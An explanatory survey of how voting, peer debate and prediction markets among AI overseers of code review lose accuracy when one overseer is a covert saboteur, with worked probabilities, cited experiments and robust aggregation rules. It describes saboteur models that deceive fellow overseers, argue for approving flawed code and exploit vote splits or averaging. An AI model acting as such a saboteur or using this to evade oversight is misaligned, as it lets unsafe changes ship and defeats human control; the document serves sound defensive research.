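# How voting, debate and prediction markets hold up when one AI overseer is a saboteur

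## Combining overseers when one may be a saboteur

An overseer is a person or AI system that judges whether another system's answer or action is correct or acceptable. To avoid relying on one overseer, an organisation can put the same question to several and use an aggregation rule to combine their judgments into one verdict or probability. The overseers can vote, discuss the question, or trade on it in a prediction market. All three mechanisms work best when every overseer is trying to get the answer right. A saboteur secretly works for a chosen or wrong outcome instead. The question is which mechanism loses the least accuracy when one overseer is a saboteur.

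Suppose an AI system has written a change to a website's customer login service, and five overseers must judge whether the change is safe to deploy. The overseers may be people, language models (AI systems that read and write text), or a mixture. The change contains a flaw that would let strangers into other people's accounts. Four overseers are honest, but the fifth wants the change approved with the flaw in it and hides this aim from the others.

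### Why one overseer is not enough

If the saboteur is the only overseer, the flawed change ships. An honest overseer may also miss the flaw, and there are two reasons to expect this with AI-written code. First, there may be too much code to review. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and warn that the quantity may overwhelm human reviewers long before AI output is too difficult for experts to follow. Second, the AI that wrote the code often reviews it too, and a reviewer that shares the author's blind spots will tend to approve the author's mistakes. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI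 coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey.

The classical argument for asking several judges is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out in modern form. The theorem assumes that a question has two possible answers, that each voter has the same probability, above one half, of being right, and that the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the (odd) number of voters grows. For example, five independent overseers who each judge correctly 80% of the time reach a correct majority about 94% of the time.

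Both assumptions can fail. If the flaw is so well hidden that each overseer has only a 40% chance of judging the change correctly, a majority of five is right about 32% of the time, which is worse than a single overseer. Independence is also hard to obtain. Secret voting stops voters from influencing one another, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, voters who rely on the same evidence, concepts or methods will still tend to be wrong together. Five copies of one language model share nearly all of these, and using the same model for every participant is common. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 141 studies describing 151 ways of running debates among language models, and 81.5% of the set-ups included debates in which every participant ran on the same model.

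Asking several overseers also keeps one compromised overseer from deciding alone, whether or not Condorcet's jury theorem applies. How much influence it keeps depends on how the overseers' judgments are combined.

### What the five overseers do under each mechanism

Under voting, each of the five overseers reads the code alone and submits "safe" or "unsafe" without seeing the others' votes. Three votes decide the verdict. If three of the honest overseers spot the flaw and the fourth misses it, the change is rejected by three votes to two, even though the saboteur votes "safe". The overseers could also submit numbers, such as the probability that the change is safe, and the aggregation rule might then be the average or the median.

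Peer debate starts the same way, with five separate answers, but the overseers then read one another's answers and reasons and revise over several rounds. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026), three language models debate for five rounds, and each round starts only after all three have finished the previous one. With five overseers, each honest one would read the saboteur's case that the change is harmless alongside the objections of those who found the flaw. A vote on the final answers usually decides the outcome. The saboteur still has one vote but gets several chances to change the other four, while the overseers who found the flaw get the same chances to show it to the one who missed it.

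"Debate" can also mean judged debate, in which two debaters argue opposite sides and a separate judge decides. For the login change, one overseer would argue for approval, another would argue against it, and a third would read both cases and rule. The judge's verdict is final, even if the remaining overseers disagree. Motger and colleagues found a single judge in 38.4% of the set-ups they surveyed.

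In a prediction market, the overseers submit trades. A share in "unsafe" pays one dollar if the change later proves unsafe and nothing otherwise, so its price, between zero and one dollar, serves as the group's probability that the change is unsafe. With only five traders there may be nobody on the other side of a trade, so experimenters often use an automated market maker that always offers to buy and sell. The usual formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), under which the price of outcome *i* is

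$$p_i = \frac{e^{q_i/b}}{\sum_j e^{q_j/b}},$$

where *q* counts the shares sold in each outcome and *b* sets how much money it takes to move the price.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) gives each AI trader 100 dollars and sets *b* to 100. The traders act one at a time in random order, for three rounds. Each sees the current price and buys only if its confidence in an answer exceeds that answer's price, spending a fraction of its money equal to the gap. Under those rules, an overseer who is 80% sure that the login change is unsafe, and who sees "unsafe" priced at 50 cents, spends 30 dollars on about 53 shares and pushes the price to about 63 cents. The next overseer sees the new price but not the reasoning behind it. After the last trade, the organisation approves the change if the price of "unsafe" is below some threshold,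 perhaps 50 cents.

In a prediction market, the saboteur buys "safe" shares whatever it believes about the code. If the change later proves unsafe, those shares pay nothing and the saboteur loses the money it spent on them, a penalty that neither voting nor debate imposes by itself. This only works if someone eventually establishes whether the code was safe. Experimenters have an answer key, but an organisation would need a later audit or a record of incidents. If nobody ever found the flaw, the organisation would pay the holders of "safe" shares, including the saboteur.

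### Saboteurs, honest mistakes and self-interest

In experiments, the saboteur is a participant planted by the experimenters. Market studies usually call this person or program a manipulator. A saboteur is defined by its aim, which varies between studies. The adversarial peer in the study by Nilayam and colleagues tries to make honest participants revise toward wrong answers. The saboteur in the login example always aims for approval, so it would vote for the right answer if the code happened to be safe. It could build up an excellent record on a run of mostly safe changes.

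An honest but mistaken overseer may cast the same vote as the saboteur. However, better evidence, more time or a colleague's explanation can change the honest overseer's mind, and its errors need not all favour one side. The saboteur may understand a flaw and still argue for approval.

A self-interested overseer cares about its own payoff, so it may skim the code or copy another overseer's answer if careful reading takes effort and the organisation pays the same for a careless verdict. Paying for accuracy, for example through a prediction market, can fix that. Payment works less well on a saboteur, who gains from the verdict itself and may accept a loss in the market to get it. The distinction between the two is not perfectly sharp, since market experimenters often create manipulators by paying them to move the price. Those manipulators also respond to money, but their extra pay depends on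 where the price ends up, whether or not it is right.

*BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) gives a similar classification for computers in a shared system. Altruistic computers follow the agreed procedure exactly, rational ones depart from it when that benefits them, and Byzantine ones may depart from it in any way and for any reason. The Byzantine class includes both saboteurs and machines that are merely broken. The scheme has no separate class for an honest overseer who follows every step but misreads the code, a case that matters a great deal when the task is judgment.

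The definition of a saboteur also requires secrecy. In a judged debate, a debater assigned to defend the wrong answer is not a saboteur, because the judge knows that one debater may have that job. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, point out that debate sometimes deliberately gives a model reason to present misleading arguments, to bring out the strongest case for each side. The overseer in the login example is a saboteur because the other four believe its opinion is sincere.

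### Where the question comes from

Condorcet's theorem and its descendants describe how often a group of fallible voters will be right. Research on fault-tolerant computing added participants who deceive. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport studied processors that must agree although some send different information to different recipients. They proved that, in general, tolerating *n* such processors requires 3*n* + 1 in total, or 2*n* + 1 with digital signatures. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease recast the problem as one of generals who must agree on a battle plan by messenger while traitors among them try to confuse the rest. They showed that, with unsigned messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total.

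Five overseers with one traitor easily meet that requirement, but it concerns only whether the honest overseers agree, not whether they are right. The four honest overseers could all agree to approve the flawed login change because none of them had understood it. The traitor in the generals' problem also relies on telling different generals different things, which a saboteur can't do in a peer debate where everybody reads the same text. The saboteur can only try to persuade the others, and the generals' problem has little bearing on persuasion.

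Economists began studying saboteurs in markets that inform decisions. Critics of a planned US market on geopolitical events, which the government abandoned in 2003, feared that terrorists would trade at a loss to distort its prices. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan write in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* that once managers or officials act on a price, anyone with a stake in their decision has a reason to move it. Economists test such manipulation in the laboratory by including traders who profit from a particular price.

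The most recent source is research on supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, a problem Bowman and colleagues call scalable oversight. In 2022 they listed debate and market-making among the proposed solutions and noted that nobody had yet shown either to work in practice. In market-making, a single debater tries to shift a judge's predicted opinion as far as it can, and there are no traders. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) combines the scores of several overseers, because any single one may not fully understand the system under supervision. For each action the AI proposes, the method adds up how far each overseer's score departs from that overseer's score for a cautious fallback, such as doing nothing. The larger the total, the harder it is for the action to go ahead. Overman and Bayati tested this on code-editing tasks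 where the hostile party was the AI under review, not an overseer. A saboteur among the overseers would corrupt the scores that the method depends on.

### How far organisations use such schemes in 2026

Code review by several AI agents is now an ordinary commercial product. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) describes a team of AI agents that examines nearly every pull request (a proposed change to a shared body of code) inside the company. Customers pay an average of 15 to 25 dollars per review. The product's documentation, *Code Review*, explains that each agent looks for a different class of problem, a further step checks the findings against how the code behaves, and the system merges and ranks what is left. This is closer to a division of labour than to a vote, since no two agents need to answer the same question. The findings neither approve nor block a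 change. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched a test version of another set of reviewing agents in November 2026.

Voting is also used commercially, in a loose form. Early versions of Bugbot, a code reviewer from the code-editor company Cursor, ran several passes over the same change, shuffling the order of the code each time, and kept only the problems found in more than one pass. *Building a better Bugbot*, a post on Cursor's forum, calls this "majority voting" and says the tool handles more than two million pull requests a month. *Bug bot efficiency* describes the launch version, which used eight passes and then a separate model to filter out false alarms. Two of the eight passes were enough to keep a problem, so the threshold was well short of a majority.

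Some organisations now let an AI reviewer approve code changes itself. According to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026), the PyTorch project, which develops a widely used machine-learning library, lets an AI reviewer approve changes from its own maintainers. This is based on a system at Meta that automatically accepts low-risk changes after safety checks, a risk score and a review by a language model. Humans still review the risky changes.

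Peer debate and prediction markets have made much less progress as approval methods. Bodkin and colleagues, writing in October 2026, knew of no documented case of a leading AI lab using scalable-oversight protocols in production. AI programs trade on public prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, as Begin and colleagues note, but those markets are used to forecast events, not to decide whether code ships.

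### What kind of evidence exists

Most of the evidence comes from experiments that test one mechanism at a time, often on question-answering rather than oversight. Motger and colleagues found that most debate studies use general-knowledge, mathematics or formal-reasoning questions, whose answers are easy to score. They also warn that comparing figures across studies is unreliable, because each debate set-up involves about a dozen design choices, many of which go unstated. Begin and colleagues, a rare exception, ran a market and a peer debate on the same questions with saboteurs present, but their questions ask a model to pick the true answer from a pair. The results may not carry over to the login change, where approving a dangerous change does far more harm than delaying a safe one and the overseers may never learn whether they were right.

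Another limit of experiments with planted saboteurs is that they cover only the saboteurs somebody thought to build. Aiyer and colleagues argued that testing a procedure against attacks its own designers thought of is not enough, because participants can invent subtler ones. They asked for proofs that hold against every strategy within stated limits. Such proofs are possible for computers exchanging messages and for some rules of voting and averaging. Nobody has one for five overseers arguing in ordinary language, so the evidence on debate has to come mostly from experiments.

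## How the damage done by a saboteur is measured

Experimenters measure sabotage by testing a group of overseers on questions with known answers, first without a saboteur and then with one. The first score is the clean baseline, and degradation is that baseline minus the second score. If five honest overseers judge 80% of code changes correctly and the group judges only 70% correctly with a saboteur in it, the degradation is 10 percentage points. That number depends heavily on how the experimenters built the saboteur and what they used as the clean baseline, so two studies that both report 10 points may have measured quite different things.

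### What the saboteur knows, wants and risks

A saboteur that doesn't know the right answer can't reliably argue against it. Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, gave their saboteur a specific wrong answer to defend in a debate among three language models. Begin and colleagues instead told theirs to work out which of two answers was right and then support the other. Their model is right about 70% of the time on its own, so a saboteur with the same error rate would support the right answer by accident on roughly 30% of the questions.

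The damage also depends on whether the saboteur can see the other answers and knows the aggregation rule. In the login example, a saboteur that learns two honest overseers have missed the flaw knows that its own vote will decide the outcome. It can learn this from a peer debate, and roughly from a market price, but not from a secret vote.

A saboteur may want any wrong answer, or one in particular. In *MADBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted three saboteurs in debates among five language models. When all three backed the same wrong answer, the group failed on 28.3% of the questions it had answered correctly in a clean run. When each saboteur picked its own wrong answer, the group failed on 11.3%. With a single saboteur, the two failure rates were 14.8% and 7.5%, but that is only about eight questions against four, a difference that could easily be chance.

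Experimenters must also decide whether to warn the honest participants. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, did not tell them that one agent was faulty. A warning can change the result substantially. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, gave some members of a three-model debate a false passage, so they were misinformed but not malicious. A one-sentence warning about unreliable information recovered up to 18 points of accuracy when the models voted at the end, and up to 28 when they decided by consensus. Since a warning might also make honest participants distrust one another, the clean baseline should include the same warning.

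Finally, a saboteur may lose something when it fails, as it does in a market. Begin and colleagues increased that loss by letting traders carry their money over across 50 questions, so a saboteur that lost early had less to spend later.

### Three possible baselines

Suppose a group of five overseers, one of them a saboteur, judges 70% of code changes correctly, and the saboteur runs on a more capable model than the four honest overseers. The experimenters could compare this result with those of three other groups that differ only in their fifth member. The numbers are invented.

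| Who has the fifth seat | Group accuracy | Degradation when the saboteur takes it |
|---|---|---|
| An honest overseer of the same kind as the other four | 80% | 10 points |
| Nobody | 77% | 7 points |
| The saboteur's own model, working honestly | 84% | 14 points |

For an organisation that fears one of its ordinary overseers will be replaced by a saboteur, the relevant loss is 10 points. The empty-seat comparison attributes 3 of those points to having four honest overseers instead of five, and the other 7 to the saboteur's actions. The loss is 14 points if the organisation brings in a stronger model to improve the group and that model turns out to be working against it. If all five overseers run on the same model, the first and third rows are identical.

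Nilayam and colleagues ran two of these three controls, and their results differ even more than the invented ones. After three copies of Llama 3.1 70B debated hard mathematics problems, 41.8% of their answers were correct. When a different model replaced one copy and worked honestly, the remaining two scored 71.1%. When that model acted as a saboteur instead, they scored 21.8%. The saboteur therefore lowered accuracy by 20 points compared with the original trio and by 49 points compared with the group that had the honest replacement. With GPT-4.1 in place of Llama, the three scores were 74.8%, 81.4% and 74.5%, so the same two comparisons give drops of 0.3 points and about 7 points.

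The effect of leaving an overseer's seat empty is awkward to test, partly because removing one voter from five makes ties possible. Begin and colleagues came close to such a test in a market with one honest trader and nine saboteurs. Under one setting the saboteurs declined 87% of their trades, and the market was right 75.2% of the time. When they traded at every turn, it was right 58.4% of the time. The margins of error are wide (about 8 and 11 points), but the comparison suggests that the saboteurs' trades caused the damage, rather than the shortage of honest traders.

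Another useful control for debate removes the discussion and keeps everything else the same. Becker and colleagues asked three copies of a model to answer separately, gave one of them the false passage to read, and took a majority vote. Debate did no better than this vote. The debating group had looked robust only because the two members who hadn't read the passage outnumbered the one who had.

### Damage that accuracy does not show

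Accuracy can hide the harm done by a saboteur who always wants approval, as in the login example. If 10 of 100 changes are unsafe, an honest group might catch 8 of them and wrongly reject 6 safe changes, for an accuracy of 92%. With the saboteur arguing for approval each time, the group might catch only 4 unsafe changes and wrongly reject only 2 safe ones. Its accuracy would still be 92%, but the number of unsafe changes that ship would rise from 2 to 6.

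The target-hit rate captures this damage by measuring how often the group ends on the outcome the saboteur was assigned. Here, counting only the unsafe changes, it rises from 20% to 60%. The 20% has to be subtracted because honest overseers sometimes reach the saboteur's preferred answer by themselves. On questions with several possible answers, a saboteur can also achieve its goal without changing accuracy, by moving the group from one wrong answer to another.

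Accuracy can fall without the saboteur persuading anybody. Amayuelas and colleagues measured both how often the group was right and how often the other models agreed with the saboteur. In GPT-3.5 debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, accuracy fell by about 26 points between the first and last rounds while agreement with the saboteur rose by 40, which looks like persuasion. But in GPT-4o debates on a general-knowledge test, accuracy fell by 6 points even though agreement with the saboteur also fell, by 10. Measuring from the first round to the last leaves out part of the damage, because the saboteur's own wrong answer already counts in the first-round vote.

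Gains and losses can also cancel out in the total. Nilayam and colleagues compared a clean GPT-4.1 group with one in which a third copy of GPT-4.1 was the saboteur. The honest seats gave 1,173 correct answers in both, but 78 answers were right only in the clean runs and a different 78 were right only in the sabotaged runs. On some problems the saboteur kept the honest models on a wrong answer. On other problems its presence seems to have stopped them from changing a right answer to a wrong one. Language models don't always answer the same question the same way, so some of these differences would probably appear between two clean runs too, and a second clean run would show how many.

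The same caution applies to the figures from Liu and colleagues, who count only questions answered correctly in the clean run and incorrectly in the sabotaged one. Ordinary variation can produce such changes, and the count leaves out changes from wrong to right. Debate researchers also track the share of honest participants' answer changes that end in a wrong answer (the harmful-revision rate) and how often a participant gives up a correct answer that all participants had shared (the flip rate). Some market experimenters test whether the price misleads outside observers.

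### Losing least and ending best

Suppose debate is right 85% of the time with honest participants and 75% with a saboteur, while a market goes from 72% to 70%. Debate loses 10 percentage points and the market only 2, but debate is still right more often. Low degradation by itself is easy to achieve, because an organisation that ignored its overseers and tossed a coin would have a degradation of zero.

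The choice is harder if sabotage pushes debate below the market. Suppose debate falls from 85% to 65%, while the market still falls from 72% to 70%. If a saboteur is present with probability *s*, debate is right 85 − 20*s* percent of the time on average and the market 72 − 2*s* percent. Debate is then the better choice unless *s* exceeds about 0.72. This calculation treats every error as equally bad, which would be wrong for the login service.

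Begin and colleagues' results show why both numbers are needed. With one saboteur among ten participants, their debate scored higher than their market, 74.0% to 67.6%. They report all-honest market scores of 67.6%, 68.0% and 70.4% from different parts of the study, so the market's degradation was between 0 and 2.8 points. But they report no all-honest debate score, so debate's degradation is unknown.

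### What has to match

A fair comparison of two mechanisms changes the aggregation rule and as little else as possible. The participants should start with the same evidence and, where possible, the same instructions. What they then learn from one another will differ, since that is part of the mechanism. Even the wording of the instructions can affect accuracy. Becker and colleagues found that, on one set of factual questions, the general instructions used for debate lowered a single Llama model's accuracy from 64% to 53% before it had debated with anyone.

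Systems being compared should also have the same number of participants and the same share of saboteurs. Huang and colleagues compared three ways of organising AI agents and found average losses of 5.5 points for hierarchies, 10.5 for groups of equals and 23.7 for chains in which each agent passes work to the next. Each system had two to five agents, one of them faulty, so the faulty share ranged from a fifth to a half. The faulty agent also had different jobs. It wrote the code in the chains, but in one of the hierarchies it was one of two debaters under a judge. These differences may explain the ranking as much as the structures do.

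The measured damage can also depend on how much computation each method is allowed. *The Consensus Trap* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares voting with a two-round debate among five models, and allows the debate twice as much generated text. Debate scored 5.2 points below voting when one or two of the five models were corrupted, and 4.0 points above it when three or four were. Debate's lower score is more convincing because it came despite the extra text, but its higher score is less convincing because the extra text might explain the gain.

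The saboteur's skill and effort are the hardest things to match, because models can differ in how well and how consistently they follow the same instruction. *The Consensus Trap* tested two models that each scored about 94% on a task that required tracking moving objects. When all five participants were instructed to favour a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 0% with Llama 3.3 70B but only to 78.1% with Llama 4 Scout. A mechanism tested only with Llama 4 Scout would look robust mostly because the saboteurs seldom followed their instructions. Huang and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 agents instructed to make subtle errors sometimes made none. The average loss was 11.4 points when all the agents used GPT-3.5 and 18.2 points when they used GPT-4o.

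Giving the saboteur identical instructions under every mechanism does not solve this. A saboteur has little to optimise in a vote, where it can only choose which answer to submit, but in a debate it can also look for better arguments. When Amayuelas and colleagues put more effort into finding persuasive arguments, a GPT-4o group's score on TruthfulQA fell by 5 points over the rounds, whereas it had previously risen by 2.6. A fairer test would give the saboteur the same time and computing power to find its best strategy under each mechanism, and then compare the worst results.

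### How many questions an experiment needs

Suppose that a group is right 75% of the time when clean and 70% with a saboteur. An experiment with too few questions will often miss this 5-point drop. Experimenters usually aim for 80% power, meaning that they would detect a real drop of this size four times out of five. They also accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. With separate questions for the two conditions, the standard calculation gives the number of questions needed in each as

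$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.75 \times 0.25 + 0.70 \times 0.30\,]}{(0.75-0.70)^2} \approx 1{,}250.$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The terms in square brackets measure how much individual right-or-wrong answers vary. Because the difference is squared, detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many questions.

Using the same questions in both conditions reduces the number needed, since a hard question tends to be hard for both groups. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared over 100,000 pairs of models and found that this typically halves the variance of the difference in scores, which would lower the requirement to around 600 questions. Two groups that share four of their five members may be more alike than two different models, in which case fewer questions would be enough.

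Most sabotage experiments are smaller. Huang and colleagues used test sets of 50 to 164 items, and Amayuelas and colleagues ran 100 questions five times. Begin and colleagues ran five market trials of 50 questions for each mix of honest traders and saboteurs, and three debate trials. Running the same 50 questions five times produces 250 answers, but these give less information than answers to 250 different questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, and repetition can remove at most two-thirds of the variance. On that assumption, 50 questions asked five times are worth about 107 questions asked once, and no amount of repetition would make them worth more than 150. An experiment with 107 questions in each condition could reliably detect only drops of about 17 points or more.

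Repeating a test measures a saboteur's damage more precisely, but only on the questions in that test. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on those questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Running 50 questions many times can establish that a saboteur does harm on those 50, but an organisation choosing how to approve code cares about harm on changes that nobody has written yet.

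Small experiments also tend to overestimate effects. If the real drop is 5 points but only a drop of 15 would count as statistically significant, the experiments that find a significant drop will be the ones that overestimated it. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, found that underpowered experiments were common in language-processing research. When an experiment makes many comparisons, some will also look significant by chance. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, re-analysed a ranking of nine language models on a test of 14,042 questions. After a correction for all 36 possible comparisons, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were no longer significant.

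Comparing how much accuracy two mechanisms lose to a saboteur is harder than detecting a loss in one. The comparison needs four scores, a clean one and a sabotaged one for each mechanism, and the uncertainty in all four adds up. If accuracies are around 70% to 75% and each score comes from a different set of questions, distinguishing a 10-point drop from a 5-point drop would take about 2,500 questions per score. Begin and colleagues used at most 250 questions for each market score in their comparison and at most 150 for each debate score.

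## Voting and averaging

In a secret vote, the saboteur has one ballot and cannot influence the other overseers. The damage it can do is therefore easy to calculate if the honest overseers make their mistakes independently.

### One hostile vote

Suppose that five honest overseers each judge a code change correctly 80% of the time. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

$$10(0.8)^3(0.2)^2 + 5(0.8)^4(0.2) + (0.8)^5 \approx 94.2\%.$$

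Now a saboteur takes one of the five seats and always votes for the wrong answer. The verdict is right only if at least three of the four honest overseers are right:

$$4(0.8)^3(0.2) + (0.8)^4 \approx 81.9\%.$$

Replacing one of the five honest overseers with a saboteur lowers accuracy by 12.3 points. If the saboteur were removed and a coin toss settled ties, the four honest overseers would be right 89.6% of the time. Losing an honest vote therefore accounts for 4.6 points of the drop, and the saboteur's vote accounts for the other 7.7.

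The fifth vote affects the verdict only when the other four split two against two. That happens on 15.4% of changes, and an honest fifth overseer would have been right on 80% of those, which gives the same 12.3-point loss. Even splits are rarer in larger groups. Among eleven overseers, the other ten split five against five on only 2.6% of changes, so one saboteur lowers the group's accuracy by only 2.1 points, from 98.8% to 96.7%.

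A larger group may also contain more saboteurs. If they make up a fifth of the group at every size, accuracy still rises, from 81.9% with five overseers to 92.7% with fifteen and 96.8% with twenty-five. But adding overseers helps only if the honest overseers' correct votes make up more than half of all votes on average. If each honest overseer is right with probability *p*, the saboteur share must stay below 1 − 1/(2*p*), which is 37.5% when *p* is 80% and about 17% when *p* is 60%. Above that limit, adding overseers in the same proportions makes the group wrong more often.

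The saboteur in the login example votes "safe" every time, so its vote is wrong only when a change is unsafe. The group of five is right on 97.3% of safe changes and 81.9% of unsafe ones. If a tenth of all changes are unsafe, replacing an honest voter with this saboteur raises overall accuracy from 94.2% to 95.7%, but it also raises the proportion of unsafe changes that ship from 5.8% to 18.1%.

### When honest overseers make the same mistakes

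Honest overseers often miss the same flaws, especially when they run on similar language models. Error correlation, written ρ, measures how far two overseers tend to be wrong on the same questions, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If every pair among *N* overseers has the same ρ, the variance of their average vote is 1 + (*N* − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent errors. Their votes are then worth only

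$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models from seven model families and found them worth about 2.2 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a figure of 3.5 for a different panel of ten. Adding overseers helps less and less, because *N*<sub>eff</sub> can never exceed 1/ρ. The formula is only approximate when some pairs are much more alike than others, but Kohli got nearly the same answer from a method that doesn't assume equal correlations.

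Such correlations can make a majority much less reliable than Condorcet's theorem suggests. On one language-understanding task, the majority of Kohli's nine models, none of which was a saboteur, was correct 72% of the time. Independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

A saboteur among eleven overseers has one vote in eleven, even if correlated errors make the other ten votes worth only a few independent ones. To swing the result, it has to overcome the honest margin, which is the number of correct honest votes minus the number of wrong ones. If ten honest overseers are each right 80% of the time, their average margin is six votes, whether or not their errors are correlated. Correlation makes the margin vary more from one change to the next, so it falls to zero more often.

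Suppose some changes are harder to judge than others, so an honest overseer's chance of being right varies from change to change. This chance averages 80% and follows a beta distribution (a standard way to model varying probabilities), with enough spread that honest overseers' errors have a correlation of 0.2. The table compares the majority's accuracy in this case with its accuracy when errors are independent.

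| Group | Independent, all honest | Independent, one saboteur | ρ = 0.2, all honest | ρ = 0.2, one saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five overseers | 94.2% | 81.9% | 87.2% | 78.2% |
| Eleven overseers | 98.8% | 96.7% | 89.5% | 86.2% |

With ten honest overseers and one saboteur, the honest margin is zero or negative on 3.3% of changes if errors are independent and on 13.8% if they are correlated. Correlation also removes much of the benefit of a larger group. Going from five overseers to eleven raises accuracy with a saboteur by about 15 percentage points when errors are independent, but by only 8 when they are correlated.

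When overseers tend to be right or wrong together, the accuracy lost to the saboteur can rise or fall. With eleven overseers, the loss grows from 2.1 points to 3.3. With five, it falls from 12.3 points to 9.0 because there are fewer even splits for the saboteur to exploit. The correlation still makes the group of five less accurate, with or without the saboteur.

### Means, medians and truncated means

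Overseers can give risk scores instead of votes. Suppose four honest overseers rate a harmless change at 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a saboteur who wants to block it reports 1.0. The mean of the five scores is 0.36 and the median is 0.2. A truncated mean, which here drops the lowest and highest scores and averages the other three, is 0.233. If the organisation blocks every change that scores above 0.3, the saboteur succeeds only if it uses the mean.

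The saboteur's score makes up a fifth of the mean, so by choosing a score between 0 and 1 it can put the mean anywhere from 0.16 to 0.36. On a scale without an upper limit, it could push the mean as high as it liked. It has limited influence on the median, because one extra score can shift the middle of the list by only half a place. The median of all five scores must fall between the second and third honest scores, which are both 0.2 here, so the saboteur has no effect. If the honest scores were 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, it could choose any median from 0.2 to 0.4, but any score above 0.4 would have the same effect as 0.4.

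The median stays within the range of the honest scores as long as fewer than half of the overseers are saboteurs. The truncated mean gives the same protection against up to *k* saboteurs if it drops the *k* lowest and *k* highest scores, because any saboteur's score that remains must lie between two honest ones. In the first example, the saboteur can move the truncated mean only between 0.167 and 0.233.

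This protection reduces precision when every overseer is honest. If their errors follow a bell curve, a large group using the median needs about 57% more scores to be as precise as one using the mean. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, found a similar trade-off with 13 language models that scored answers on several qualities. They corrupted up to half of the scores and compared the mean with the geometric median, which is the set of scores with the smallest total distance from all the judges' sets. The geometric median was more accurate whenever the corruption was biased, and the mean was better under ordinary random noise.

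The advantage depended on the type of corruption. It was about 19% when corrupted judges gave scores that could look reasonable for each quality separately but not in combination. It reached several orders of magnitude when they gave scores far outside the permitted scale, but an organisation could catch most of those with a simple range check. Acharya and colleagues generated the corrupted scores with fixed formulas, so the experiment doesn't show what a saboteur could do by tailoring its scores to the rule.

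The median has a more serious drawback for the login service. Suppose only one honest overseer finds the flaw and reports 0.95, while the other three honest overseers report 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and the saboteur reports 0. The mean is 0.27, the truncated mean about 0.13 and the median 0.1, so with a blocking threshold of 0.25, only the mean stops the change. A rule that limits the influence of an extreme liar also limits the influence of an honest overseer who notices something the others missed.

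### The best rule against the worst case

*Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2025) asks which rule gives the best guarantee when nobody knows how the honest participants' errors are related. Applied to the login example, *n* overseers vote on whether a change is unsafe, and *k* of them are saboteurs, so the saboteur share is γ = *k*/*n*. A fraction μ of changes are unsafe. Each honest overseer votes "unsafe" with probability *a* when the change is unsafe and with probability *b* when it is safe. The saboteurs know the right answer, see the honest votes and can coordinate.

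The organisation chooses a rule *f* that turns the number of "unsafe" votes, *x*, into a number between 0 and 1. The error is the distance between this number and the truth, ω, which is 1 for an unsafe change and 0 for a safe one. Guo and Kong compare the rule with an ideal judge who sees only the honest votes, *x*<sub>T</sub>, and knows exactly how the honest overseers' errors are related. The rule's regret is its average error minus the ideal judge's. Raw error would be a poor guide, because some patterns of honest votes contain too little information for any rule to do well. The task is to find the rule with the smallest regret in the worst case:

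$$\min_f \max_{\theta,\sigma}\; \mathbb{E}\,|f(x)-\omega| - \mathbb{E}\,|\text{opt}_\theta(x_T)-\omega|.$$

Here θ is the pattern of honest votes and σ is the saboteurs' strategy. An imaginary opponent chooses both after seeing the rule.

Guo and Kong proved that the best rule is the *k*-truncated mean, provided that the saboteur share is small enough. With yes-or-no votes, this rule is

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}0 & x\le k\\[2pt] \dfrac{x-k}{n-2k} & k<x<n-k\\[2pt] 1 & x\ge n-k.\end{cases}$$

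Writing μ̄ for 1 − μ, the condition on the saboteur share is

$$\gamma \le \min\left(\frac{a}{1+a},\; \frac{1-b}{2-b},\; \frac{\mu a-\bar\mu b}{\mu+\mu a-\bar\mu b},\; \frac{\bar\mu(1-b)-\mu(1-a)}{\bar\mu+\bar\mu(1-b)-\mu(1-a)}\right).$$

If safe and unsafe changes are equally common and an honest overseer is right 80% of the time on both, the limit is 37.5%, the same as for a large majority vote with independent errors. Above that limit, the best rule is to give the same answer every time, regardless of what the overseers say.

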